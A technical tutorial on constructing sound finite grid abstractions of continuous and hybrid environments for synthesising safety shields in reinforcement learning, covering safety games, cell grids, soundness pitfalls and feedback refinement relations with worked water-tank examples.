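# Building sound finite abstractions of an environment for shield synthesis

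## Why a shield needs a finite model of its environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act through trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many steps it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid dangerous states, even when they are penalized. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 if the ball came to rest. The learned strategy needed only about 48 hits in two minutes, but it was still not safe. Across their test cases, larger penalties reduced safety violations but did not rule them out.

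A shield is a filter between the agent and the environment that blocks unsafe actions. In its simplest form, it maps each state to the set of actions the agent may take there. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 as guards for reactive systems in general, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In that paper, the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

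Someone has to work out beforehand which actions are dangerous, and the danger may lie far ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet. So a shield needs a model of what the environment can do over any number of future steps.

### States, actions and successors

The model is a control system with a set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the possible next states. The agent chooses an action at regular intervals and holds it constant until the next decision. The time between decisions is the control period, τ. The successor set F(x, a) contains every state the system can be in at the next decision if it is now in state x and the agent takes action a. This set can contain several states because the agent does not control everything. The safe set S contains the acceptable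 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case. If x is the level and τ is one second, then F(x, open) is the interval from x to x + 2, and F(x, close) is the interval from x − 1 to x. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the controller must also keep each valve setting for at least three seconds, so the full state consists of the level, the valve's setting and how long the valve has been in that setting.

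This mathematical description is called the concrete system. It usually has infinitely many states. For example, the tank's level can be any real number in a range.

### The safety game

Finding the safe actions amounts to solving a two-player game. The agent picks an action, an opponent picks any state from the successor set, and the agent wins if the play never leaves S. The opponent stands for everything outside the agent's control, such as water demand. A strategy that wins against every choice the opponent could make also wins when the successor is determined by chance, as it is with real demand.

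The solution starts from the safe states and repeatedly throws out those in which every action is a risk:

W₀ = S, and Wᵢ₊₁ = { x ∈ Wᵢ : there is an action a with F(x, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }

Each Wᵢ holds the states from which the agent can be certain of staying safe for i more steps. If a round removes nothing, the iteration has ended, and the set W that remains is the winning region: the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield then allows, in each state x of W, the actions

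σ(x) = { a : F(x, a) ⊆ W }

In the tank example, suppose the safe levels are 1 to 99 litres (the reason for excluding 0 and 100 comes below). The first round removes every state in which the valve must stay open for one more second and the level is above 97, because another 2 litres could carry it past 99. The next round removes the states with two more seconds to go and a level above 95. A tank at 98 litres with its valve closed survives because the valve can stay closed, but opening it could lead to a state already removed. Working back one more second gives 93 litres as the highest level at which the valve may open, which is the limit Alshiekh and colleagues report for their shield. The valve may close only at 4 litres or above, because the tank can lose 3 litres during the three seconds the valve stays closed.

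The map σ is the most permissive shield, meaning that it allows every action that keeps the game winnable. It also allows at least one action in every state of W, because the computation of W removes any state with no allowed action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this second property "nonblocking" and proves it before proving safety. Without this property, a shield could prevent all unsafe actions by forbidding every action, which would make it useless.

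### Why the iteration wants a finite model

The procedure must end if the model has finitely many states. Each round either removes at least one state or changes nothing, in which case the procedure stops. A model with a million states therefore needs at most a million rounds.

On a continuous state space, the number of rounds has no such bound. For example, suppose a system's state is one number, its only action doubles that number at every step, and its safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. The first round leaves the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, the next leaves −1/4 to 1/4, and so on. The true winning region is the single point 0, which no round reaches. Stopping early doesn't help, because after ten rounds the interval still extends about a thousandth on either side of 0, and the system eventually leaves the safe set from every point in it except 0.

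The same problem occurs in linear systems. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, study the same iteration for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the input, plus a bounded disturbance. The iterates converge to the winning region, which Rungger and Tabuada call the maximal robust controlled invariant set. But in one of the most popular settings, a controllable linear system without disturbance whose constraints are flat-sided regions around the origin, the iteration generally does not reach this set in finitely many rounds. The intermediate sets generally can't be used to construct a controller that keeps the system safe forever. Rungger and Tabuada solve this by requiring successors to land inside the previous set by a small margin. That version stops after finitely many rounds and gives a smaller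 set that a controller can use, although in the worst case the computation needed for the set operations grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Outside linear systems, even a single round can be impossible to compute, because it requires deciding which states the system can reach. Many controlled machines are hybrid, meaning that their state changes continuously but sometimes jumps, as a ball's velocity does when it hits the floor. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that no algorithm can decide in general which states such systems reach. This holds even for a finite machine with ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. Brorholt and colleagues note that the question is decidable for the bouncing ball, though deciding it may take doubly exponential time, and that dynamics with trigonometric functions can make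 it undecidable.

The usual solution is an abstraction, a finite model in which each state stands for a set of concrete states called a cell. Cells are often the boxes of a grid. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) describes such methods as running the fixed-point iteration on the finite model, so they never handle the infinite state space during the iteration. However, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) restricts itself to finitely many actions and to states that are either discrete or continuous in a few dimensions, because the number of abstract states explodes beyond those limits.

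Building a finite model still requires determining which cells can follow which, and for a hybrid system the exact answer may be uncomputable. An approximation is enough, provided that it includes every transition that can occur, even if it also includes some that cannot.

### What the 2018 paper asks of its abstraction

In the AAAI 2018 version of their work, Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction to be conservative with respect to the real environment. An observer function assigns each concrete state a label, such as "between 3 and 4 litres". The abstraction is a finite automaton that reads pairs of actions and labels. To be conservative, it must accept every sequence of pairs that the environment can produce, though it may also accept others. The environment can have infinitely many states, and its designers may know it only approximately.

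The finite model needs to describe only what can happen, without rewards or probabilities. In the tank example, the agent's whole task is to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the abstraction leaves energy out. It has 100 levels of one litre each. A second automaton, for the safety rules, has six states that track the valve's recent history. The product of the two automata, with one extra state for a violation and one for behaviour that the abstraction excludes, is a game of 602 states. Computing the shield took less than a second.

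The labels need to record only what affects safety, because the game concerns only safety. Adding the tank's colour to the concrete state, for example, would leave the game unchanged. The amount of computation needed to produce a shield therefore depends on the safety rules and the abstraction, not on irrelevant parts of the full state. A feature that does affect safety can also be left out, but then the model has to allow for every effect the feature might have. If hotter water left the tank faster, a model without temperature would need an outflow range wide enough for every temperature.

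Current practice still follows this pattern. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a software library that computes shields from a model containing only the safety-relevant features. The user writes a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of that model. For worst-case guarantees, the user can replace random transitions with an adversary's choices, which gives the game described above. Since the rest of the workflow is automated, Pranger and Könighofer regard writing the model as the remaining requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues had already listed the need for a model as the main downside of shielding, and argued that a model is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state.

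They also prove that their shields interfere as little as is safely possible given only the abstraction. For any action that a shield blocks, they construct another environment that fits the same abstraction and in which the action has some probability of leading to a violation. A shield built with more knowledge of the environment could often safely permit more actions.

### Which way to err

The central rule is that the abstraction must weaken the agent and strengthen the opponent (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, *Counterexample-guided Planning*, 2012). The opponent can move from one cell to another if at least one concrete state in the first cell allows it, while the agent can make a move only if every concrete state in the cell allows it. *Predicate Abstraction for Reactive Synthesis* (Walker and Ryzhyk) states the same condition and similarly distinguishes cells that lie wholly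 inside a set of states from those that only overlap it.

For a shield, this means that the model over-approximates the environment's behaviour by including every possible successor and perhaps some impossible ones. It under-approximates the safe set by counting a cell as safe only if every state in it is safe. Similarly, it counts an action as available in a cell only if the action is available in every state there. In the tank example, the lowest label, "below 1 litre", covers both an empty tank and one with half a litre left, so the automaton treats the whole cell as unsafe. It treats the top litre as unsafe for the same reason, which is why the safe levels ran from 1 to 99.

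A shield built from an unsound abstraction can permit unsafe actions. Suppose the three-second rule no longer applies, the tank overflows at 99.5 litres, and the cells are again one litre wide. Opening the valve for one second can add up to 2 litres, so a tank in the cell between 97 and 98 litres can reach the cell between 99 and 100. That cell counts as unsafe because part of it lies above the rim, so a correct shield forbids opening the valve. If the modeller under-approximates the environment by assuming that an open valve always adds exactly 1 litre, the only successor is the cell between 98 and 99, and the shield permits opening the valve. A real tank at 97.8 litres can then rise to 99.8 and overflow. The same thing can happen if the modeller keeps the correct successors but counts the top cell as safe because half of it is. The shield can also fail if the model overstates which actions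 are available. For example, if an emergency drain works only above 98.5 litres but the model makes it available throughout the cell between 98 and 99, the shield may rely on the drain at 98.2 litres, where it does nothing.

Brorholt and colleagues ran into the first of these errors. They estimated the bouncing ball's transitions by simulating from a few points in each cell, which can miss successors and so under-approximates the environment. On one grid, with two points per dimension, the shield allowed an unsafe run when they tested it with a random agent. With four points per dimension on the same grid, they found no unsafe run in a million episodes, which is strong statistical evidence of safety but not proof.

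With a sound abstraction, an agent that can win the abstract game can also win the concrete one. An agent that loses the abstract game may still be able to win the concrete one, because the abstraction can give the opponent moves that no concrete state allows. A shield computed on a poor abstraction therefore tends to forbid safe actions.

An abstraction is sound when every shield that is safe on it is also safe on the concrete system. Following the rule of direction makes an abstraction sound, and the formal relations between the two models make this provable. But the concrete system is itself a mathematical model, and its maximum inflow of 2 litres per second is an assumption. If a worn valve lets in 2.5 litres per second, a tank that starts at the permitted 93 litres can reach 100.5 in three seconds, even though the proof is correct. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, behaviour outside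 the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, because the agent has to play correctly only in environments that fit the model. Checking whether the physical tank fits the model requires measurement.

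## Dividing the state space into cells

The most common way to build cells is to lay a rectangular grid over the state space. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this automatically. Coshy is part of Uppaal, a program for modelling and checking timed systems. The user supplies a model, a safety property, and each variable's range and number of cells, and the tool computes a shield.

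### Building the grid

For each dimension i, the modeller chooses a cell width γᵢ and an offset ωᵢ, which fixes where the grid lines fall. A cell is a box with one whole number pᵢ per dimension as its index. Its side in dimension i is the interval

[ωᵢ + pᵢγᵢ, ωᵢ + (pᵢ + 1)γᵢ)

Rounding (xᵢ − ωᵢ)/γᵢ down in each dimension gives the cell of a state x. The grid consists of all boxes that overlap the bounded state space. For the bouncing ball, Coshy's example query divides the velocity range from −13 to 13 metres per second into 1,300 cells, each 0.02 wide. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) used the same width in every dimension, which is awkward when one variable is in metres and another in radians.

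Each box includes its lower edge and excludes its upper edge, so every state belongs to exactly one cell. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) uses closed boxes instead. A state on a shared edge then belongs to both neighbours, and the controller has to work whichever of the two the sensor reports. To handle measurement errors, the paper enlarges every cell by the size of the error. Closed boxes add transitions. If filling a tank adds exactly 1 litre, the half-open cell [2, 3) leads only to [3, 4). The closed cell [2, 3] leads to [3, 4], which shares an endpoint with both [2, 3] and [4, 5], so the closed cell has three successors.

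The grid becomes a game once each cell has a safety label and a list of successors. A cell is safe only if it lies wholly inside the safe set S. Cell C leads to cell C′ under action a if at least one state in C can reach at least one state in C′:

C →ᵃ C′ exactly when F(x, a) ∩ C′ ≠ ∅ for some x in C

If successors are random, every successor with positive probability density counts as possible. The iteration from the previous section then runs on cells instead of states. At run time, the shield looks up the cell of the current state and allows the actions that are safe for that cell. Brorholt and colleagues state as a theorem that these actions are also safe for the concrete system.

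Most of the work is in computing the transitions. The tutorial *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) encloses the successors of each cell in a box and tests that box against every cell in the grid. With 1,000 cells, this takes a million tests. On a regular grid, it is faster to round down the box's lower and upper corners to get the first and last index in each dimension. Every cell from the first to the last is a successor.

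### A tank with six safe cells

A simpler tank than the one in the previous section has level x, which becomes x + u + w after one control period. The agent chooses u = +1 (fill) or u = −1 (drain), and the disturbance w can take any value from −0.3 to 0.3. The safe set is [2, 8). With cells of width 1 and an offset of 0, the safe cells are [2, 3), [3, 4) and so on up to [7, 8).

If the level starts in the cell [4, 5), filling brings it to at least 4 + 1 − 0.3 = 4.7 and below 5 + 1 + 0.3 = 6.3. This range overlaps the cells [4, 5), [5, 6) and [6, 7). Draining brings the level into [2.7, 4.3), which overlaps [2, 3), [3, 4) and [4, 5). The table labels each cell by its lower edge.

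| Cell | Level after filling | Cells reached | Level after draining | Cells reached | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [2.7, 4.3) | 2, 3, 4 | [0.7, 2.3) | 0, 1, 2 | fill |
| 3 | [3.7, 5.3) | 3, 4, 5 | [1.7, 3.3) | 1, 2, 3 | fill |
| 4 | [4.7, 6.3) | 4, 5, 6 | [2.7, 4.3) | 2, 3, 4 | fill, drain |
| 5 | [5.7, 7.3) | 5, 6, 7 | [3.7, 5.3) | 3, 4, 5 | fill, drain |
| 6 | [6.7, 8.3) | 6, 7, 8 | [4.7, 6.3) | 4, 5, 6 | drain |
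| 7 | [7.7, 9.3) | 7, 8, 9 | [5.7, 7.3) | 5, 6, 7 | drain |

Cells 0, 1, 8 and 9 are unsafe. Each of the six safe cells has at least one action that leads only to safe cells, so the first round removes nothing, the iteration stops, and all six are winning. The agent has a free choice only on [4, 6). It must fill at lower levels and drain at higher ones.

The shield is stricter than it needs to be. A tank at 3.5 could drain safely, since it would end between 2.2 and 2.8. But a tank at 3.1 could drop to 1.8, and the shield blocks draining at both levels because they share a cell.

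The offset of the grid also matters. If the grid lines move by half a unit, the cells [1.5, 2.5) and [7.5, 8.5) straddle the edges of the safe set and count as unsafe. Only five safe cells remain, from [2.5, 3.5) to [6.5, 7.5). Solving the game again gives a free choice only on [4.5, 5.5), half the previous range, even though the cells are the same size. It is therefore better to put grid lines on the boundaries of the safe set where possible.

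### States outside the grid

Peper and colleagues list failing to cover the whole state space with cells as one of four typical errors by inexperienced modellers. Their own worked example contains a slip of this kind. The vehicle's position ranges from 0 to 50 along one axis and from 0 to 40 along the other, but the grid lines for the two axes are swapped. As written, the grid has no cells for positions beyond 40 on the longer axis, where about half of the circular goal region lies.

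A system may leave the range that its grid covers. For example, a falling ball can exceed a grid's limit of 13 metres per second. Coshy therefore adds a catch-all cell for everything outside the bounds. Once the play enters this cell, it stays there. By default, the tool raises an error if a simulation leaves the bounds. The user can instead declare the outside safe or unsafe, or have the tool classify it by sampling some states there.

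Declaring everything outside the grid unsafe is always sound, though it may forbid many safe actions. Reissig and colleagues get the same effect with unbounded "overflow" cells in which no action is available, so a controller has to avoid them. Declaring the outside safe can make the shield unsound. Suppose the grid for the small tank covers only [2, 8) and the modeller calls everything else safe. Then no action in any cell can lead to an unsafe cell, so the shield allows every action, and a tank at 7.9 can be filled to 9.2. This option is sound only if no action taken outside the grid can lead to an unsafe state or back into a losing cell.

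For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues compared two of these choices. When the tool sampled the outside, it tried states such as a ball at rest in the model's "Stop" mode with a recorded speed of 26 metres per second. Such a state may never occur, but it violates the safety property, so the tool treated the whole outside as unsafe. The resulting shield forbade hitting a ball that was already fast. Declaring the outside safe gave a more permissive shield, and an agent trained under it had no unsafe runs in 10,000. This is plausible here because a ball that leaves the range at high speed is far from coming to rest, but that argument depends on physics that the grid does not represent.

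### Angles

An angle needs different treatment because it wraps around. A vehicle that keeps turning left passes 180 degrees and continues from −180. If the model instead counted the total angle turned, the grid would need infinitely many cells.

Reissig and colleagues solve this by letting one cell stand for a range of angles and all copies of that range shifted by full turns. To decide whether cell C leads to cell C′, they check whether the successors of C overlap any shifted copy of C′. In their example of a vehicle in a maze, 35 cells of about 10 degrees each cover every orientation.

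Software can easily get the wrap-around wrong. Suppose the cells are 10 degrees wide and a vehicle in the cell [170, 180) turns by 5 to 15 degrees. Its new heading lies between 175 and 195 degrees, which wraps to 175 to 180 or −180 to −165. A program that first converts the end points to 175 and −165 and then takes everything between them gets the wrong side of the circle. The model becomes imprecise because it includes dozens of impossible successors, and unsound because it misses the cell [−180, −170), which the vehicle can reach. Computing the interval first and wrapping it afterwards avoids the error.

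The construction also requires the dynamics to be the same after every full turn. This condition fails for a robot arm whose cable winds up as it rotates and for a safety rule that limits the number of turns. In both cases, the state must also include the number of turns.

### Discrete modes and omitted variables

Many systems have modes as well as continuous variables. The ball in Coshy's model is either in the air or stopped, and the state of Alshiekh and colleagues' hot-water tank includes the recent history of its valve. The usual solution is to make one copy of the grid for each mode, which multiplies the number of cells by the number of modes. Each cell then belongs to a single mode, so if the only safety requirement is that the ball never stops, a cell's mode determines whether it is safe.

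Including every variable would make most grids far too large, so modellers leave some out. Coshy still needs values for the omitted variables when it simulates the model, and it always uses their initial values. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can make a shield unsound. As a rule of thumb, they consider it appropriate to omit a variable if it has the same value at every decision or if it only tracks performance. In the ball model, this rule covers the clock that measures the time to the next decision, which is always zero when the agent acts, and the count of hits, which affects only the cost. It does not cover the ball's mode. If the mode were omitted, Coshy would test every cell with the ball in the air, so every cell would look safe and the shield would allow every action.

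A less obvious failure occurs when an omitted variable changes the size of an effect. Suppose filling the small tank usually adds 1 unit, but adds 1.8 when the supply pressure is high. If the grid omits pressure and the simulation always uses the normal value, the shield allows filling on [5, 6), as in the table. At high pressure, a tank at 5.9 can reach exactly 8, which is unsafe. A sound model without pressure would have to include the successors for both pressures.

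Omitting variables can also greatly reduce computation without any loss. In the cart-pole problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state has four variables: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and speed. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) computed a shield from the pole's two variables alone, dividing each into 30 cells. This gives a grid of 900 cells, compared with 810,000 at the same resolution over all four variables.

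Brorholt and colleagues omit the cart's position and velocity because, they say, the safety property concerns only the pole. The omission is sound only if those variables also have no effect on the pole's motion. This holds in their equations, where the pole's angular acceleration depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or velocity. If the model included friction between the cart and its track, the cart's direction of travel would matter and the omission would no longer be sound. The shield does not keep the cart on its track. They leave that to the learning agent, which is penalised if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the start.

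### Limits on speed and acceleration

A safety rule may also concern something the state does not record. If the state includes velocity, a speed limit is just another boundary of the safe set. If it includes only position, the shield has to infer speed from successive positions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, work out how much history this takes. They define speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as differences between positions one control period apart:

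speed = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)/τ

acceleration = (xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/τ²

jerk = (xₜ − 3xₜ₋₁ + 3xₜ₋₂ − xₜ₋₃)/τ³

Speed has order 1, acceleration order 2 and jerk order 3. A constraint of order k depends on k + 1 consecutive states. The last of these is the successor that the shield is checking, so the shield needs to store only the other k, which include the current state. For a speed limit, it needs to store only the current position, and it blocks any action that could carry the car too far in one step. For an acceleration limit, it also needs the previous position.

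For example, suppose a car moves along whole-numbered positions, its speed can change by at most 1 per step, and there is a wall at 15. A car parked at position 10 is safe. A car that has just moved from 6 to 10 has a speed of 4, so even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves to 13 and then hits the wall at 15. A shield that uses only the current position can't handle both cases correctly, because the position is 10 in each.

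Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, k stored states are necessary as well as sufficient. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a game that a controller can win with k stored states but not with k − 1. The environment reveals one bit, the agent passes through k − 1 identical-looking cells, and it must then reproduce the bit. By that point, the state that revealed the bit is the oldest of the last k, so an agent that stores fewer states cannot recover the bit.

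The shield computation treats each history as a state of a larger game. With 100 positions and a jerk limit, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 histories of three positions, but most cannot occur. If the car can reach at most seven positions in one step, at most 100 × 7 × 7 = 4,900 histories are possible, and restricting the computation to these gives the same shield on all of them. The computation also solves the constraints one order at a time, discarding histories that already lose at a lower order. On one grid of about 540 by 120 positions, this took 24 seconds, while solving the highest-order constraint directly had not finished after a minute. When the lower orders ruled out nothing, neither method was consistently faster. The order-by-order method took 3.9 seconds against 3.7 for the direct method in one case, and 1.4 against 1.9 in another.

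History-based constraints can miss violations at the start of a run, when there are too few states to compute an acceleration. A formula that combines position, speed and acceleration limits is not checked at all until there are enough states, so the car could hit a wall in its first two states without violating the formula. The order-by-order method avoids this by enforcing each limit as soon as it can be evaluated.

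Rounding positions to cells is a bigger problem. Cano and colleagues start from a finite set of positions and leave the effect on the underlying continuous motion to future work. Suppose cells are 0.05 metres wide and the control period τ is 0.1 seconds. Two positions in neighbouring cells can be almost 0.1 metres apart, so a car with a computed speed of 0.5 metres per second may really be moving at almost 1. For acceleration, the error can approach 2 × 0.05/0.1² = 10 metres per second squared. To guarantee a limit on the real motion, the modeller would have to subtract the possible error from the limit, but here the error is larger than any ordinary acceleration limit. Shortening the control period makes the error worse unless the cells shrink too. Where the model allows it, recording velocity as a separate variable is often better.

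### How the number of cells grows

Every additional variable multiplies the size of the grid. With n cells per variable and d variables, the grid has nᵈ cells:

| Variables | 10 cells per variable | 100 cells per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the count by 2ᵈ, which is 4 for two variables and 64 for six.

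Coshy's grid for the bouncing ball divides velocity into 1,300 intervals and height into 550. With two modes, this gives 1,430,000 cells, and Coshy took 218 seconds to compute the shield. If the ball could also move sideways, with the same resolution for its sideways position and velocity, the grid would have about a trillion cells. If the time per cell stayed the same, the computation would take almost five years.

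The number of transitions grows even faster when each cell has more successors. For a vehicle in a maze, Reissig and colleagues use a grid of 51 × 51 × 35 = 91,035 cells and 49 possible inputs. The finite model has 37,266,181 transitions, or about eight for each pair of cell and input. Their model of an aircraft landing has 210 cells in each of three dimensions, about 9.3 million in all, and only 20 inputs, but it has about 9.38 billion transitions, roughly 51 per pair. Storing them at four bytes each would take more than 37 gigabytes.

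The shape of the cells affects this number too. In *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017) keep the volume of a cell fixed and choose its proportions to minimize the predicted number of transitions. This reduces the work for a given number of cells, but the work still grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for every method based on a uniform grid.

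## The relations that carry a guarantee from the finite model to the system

Solving the safety game on a grid gives a map from cells to allowed actions. Whether those actions are also safe in the concrete system depends on how the two models are connected. They are connected by a relation R, a set of pairs (x, q) where the abstract state q stands for the concrete state x. On a grid, R contains (x, q) when x lies in the cell q. The guarantee comes from further conditions on the transitions from x and q.

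### Why ordinary simulation is not enough

R is a simulation if, for every pair (x, q) in R, the states x and q have the same label, such as "safe", and whenever the concrete system can move from x to x′, the abstraction can move from q to some q′ with (x′, q′) in R. Matching a concrete run step by step then gives an abstract run with the same labels. So if no abstract run reaches an unsafe state, no concrete run does either. Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, note that checking simulation between finite models takes polynomial time, whereas comparing their sets of complete runs is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known for it.

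Simulation is enough for a system that runs by itself, but not for one in which an agent chooses actions. Take the small tank, where filling or draining changes the level by 1, give or take 0.3, and the safe levels are [2, 8). Suppose the modeller adds an action "reset" that takes the level to 5 from anywhere. The enlarged model still simulates the tank, because simulation allows extra transitions. But a controller could now let the level rise to 7.9 and rely on a reset that doesn't exist. An abstraction must strengthen the opponent and weaken the agent, and simulation ensures only the first.

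### Alternating simulation

In 1998, Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced alternating simulation, which matches the two players' moves in opposite directions. Write A(x) for the actions available in x, and use hats for the abstraction, so that F̂(q, b) contains the abstract successors of q under action b. The version that Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, use requires the following for every pair (x, q) in R:

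for every b ∈ Â(q) there is an a ∈ A(x) such that for every x′ ∈ F(x, a) there is a q′ ∈ F̂(q, b) with (x′, q′) ∈ R

The condition requires that for every action b of the abstract controller, the concrete controller has a matching action a. Whichever successor x′ the environment then picks, the abstraction must have a successor q′ that represents it. The fictitious reset fails this condition at 7.9, where no real action brings the level to 5.

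The order of the choices matters because each may depend on the ones before it. If q′ had to be chosen before x′, a single abstract state would have to represent every possible successor. Filling a tank from 4.8 leaves it between 5.5 and 6.1, a range that spans two cells, so the ordinary grid would fail this stricter test.

Alternating simulation lets us turn any controller for the abstraction into one for the concrete system. The concrete controller tracks the current abstract state q. At each step, it gets an action b from the abstract controller, applies a matching concrete action a, observes the next state x′ and picks a matching abstract state q′. A shield that only looks up the current cell has neither the exact state x nor the memory of q that this procedure uses.

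### Two defects

Reissig and colleagues showed with small counterexamples that both requirements can be unavoidable. Their first concrete system has three states and two actions:

| State | Next state under action 0 | Next state under action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The abstraction merges states 2 and 3 into one state, called M here, and its action 0 leads from M to state 1. Alternating simulation permits this because the concrete controller can reach state 1 in one step from either state, by taking action 1 in state 2 or action 0 in state 3.

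Suppose the concrete controller can see only that the system is in M. Action 0 leaves a system in state 2 where it is, and action 1 does the same for a system in state 3. No action works for both states, so the controller needs to know the exact state.

A shield has an additional problem because it doesn't translate actions. When the agent proposes "fill", the shield either allows it or blocks it. Suppose a modeller merges all safe levels of the small tank into one abstract state whose only action, "fill", leads back to the same state. This satisfies alternating simulation because the concrete system can match the abstract "fill" by filling below 5 and draining from 5 upwards, which keeps the level between 2.7 and 7.3. A shield built from this abstraction would allow filling at every safe level, including 7.9.

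The other counterexample concerns memory. Both models use the same actions, but two abstract states represent the same concrete state. The abstract controller is memoryless and takes action 0 in one and action 1 in the other. The abstraction enters one or the other depending on where it came from. The concrete state doesn't record this, so a concrete controller has to remember it. Reissig and colleagues point out that, in general, the refined controller contains the whole abstraction as a component, so implementing it often takes too many resources.

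### Feedback refinement relations

Reissig and colleagues introduced the feedback refinement relation to remove both defects. Every concrete state must have at least one abstract state that stands for it, and every pair (x, q) must meet two conditions:

1. Availability: every action available in q is also available in x, or Â(q) ⊆ A(x).
2. Successors: for every a ∈ Â(q) and every x′ ∈ F(x, a), every abstract state that stands for x′ belongs to F̂(q, a).

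Both models now take the same action, and the abstraction must include every match for x′ instead of just one. The merged state M fails the successor condition because action 0 can leave the system in state 2, and M is not among its own successors under that action. The one-state tank also fails, since filling at 7.9 leads out of the safe levels. When cells don't overlap, each x′ lies in exactly one cell, so including one match is the same as including every match. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) notes that a feedback refinement relation is then an alternating simulation in which both systems use the same action.

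For grid cells, the successor condition is the rule that defines the grid's transitions. Any numerical over-approximation of the successors also satisfies it.

These conditions can increase the number of successor cells the abstraction must include. Calbert and colleagues compare abstractions built from overlapping round cells. In their illustration, four cells are enough to cover everything the system can reach from one cell, and alternating simulation needs only those four. If every cell that touches the reachable region must be included, there are 15. The opponent in the safety game then has more moves, so the shield may have to forbid more actions.

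Using the same action throughout a cell can also spread the successors out. Suppose the next state is 2x + u and x lies in [0, 1). With a fixed u, the successors fill an interval of width 2. If a low-level controller sets u = v − 1.5x, the next state is 0.5x + v and the interval has width 0.5. Calbert and colleagues call such a controller an interface. They prove that the concrete system combined with a suitable interface always has a feedback refinement relation to the abstraction. A shield can therefore let the agent choose v and have the interface compute u, provided the interface can measure x.

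### Why a shield looked up by cell is safe

Let Ŵ be the winning region of the abstract game and σ̂(C) the set of actions the abstract shield allows in cell C. The solution of the game has three properties:

- Every cell in Ŵ lies wholly inside the safe set S.
- Every cell in Ŵ has at least one allowed action.
- If C is in Ŵ and a is in σ̂(C), then a is available in C and F̂(C, a) ⊆ Ŵ.

At run time, the shield finds a cell C that contains the current state x and allows the actions in σ̂(C). Suppose that set membership is a feedback refinement relation and that every cell containing the initial state x₀ is in Ŵ. Then at every decision, whatever the agent and the environment have done so far, every cell containing the current state is in Ŵ.

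The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the first decision by assumption. Now suppose it holds for xₜ. The shield finds some cell C containing xₜ, and the agent picks some a in σ̂(C). By the availability condition, the system can carry out a in xₜ. The environment then picks some successor xₜ₊₁ in F(xₜ, a). Let C′ be any cell that contains xₜ₊₁. By the successor condition, C′ belongs to F̂(C, a), and all of F̂(C, a) lies in Ŵ because the shield allowed a. So C′ is in Ŵ, and the claim holds for xₜ₊₁.

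Safety follows because the current state always lies in a cell of Ŵ, that cell lies inside S, and the shield always allows at least one action there. The proof covers only the states at decision times, not those between them.

In a short run of the small tank, with cells of width 1, the level starts at 4.6. This is in the cell [4, 5), where the shield allows both actions. The agent chooses to drain, and the proof doesn't depend on its reason. The disturbance takes away another 0.3, so the level falls to 3.3. This is in [3, 4), where the shield allows only filling, so the next level is between 4.0 and 4.6.

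Each kind of unsound abstraction breaks one step of the proof. Missing successors violate the successor condition, and actions wrongly listed as available violate the availability condition. If the modeller counts a partly unsafe cell as safe, the cells in Ŵ may extend outside S.

### What a shield needs beyond a single controller

A shield's guarantee has to hold for every sequence of allowed actions, because the agent chooses among them and may explore at random. An ordinary controller fixes one action for each state, so its guarantee has to cover only that action. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) includes the stronger requirement in its definition of a safety controller. The controller maps each state to a set of allowed actions, and its domain, the states where this set is not empty, must lie inside the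 safe set. Every allowed action must be available, and all its successors must lie in the domain.

The last requirement rules out shields that look only one step ahead. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, opening the valve at 96 litres is safe for one second, because the level reaches at most 98. After that the shield has no safe action left, because the three-second rule keeps the valve open and the level could reach 100.

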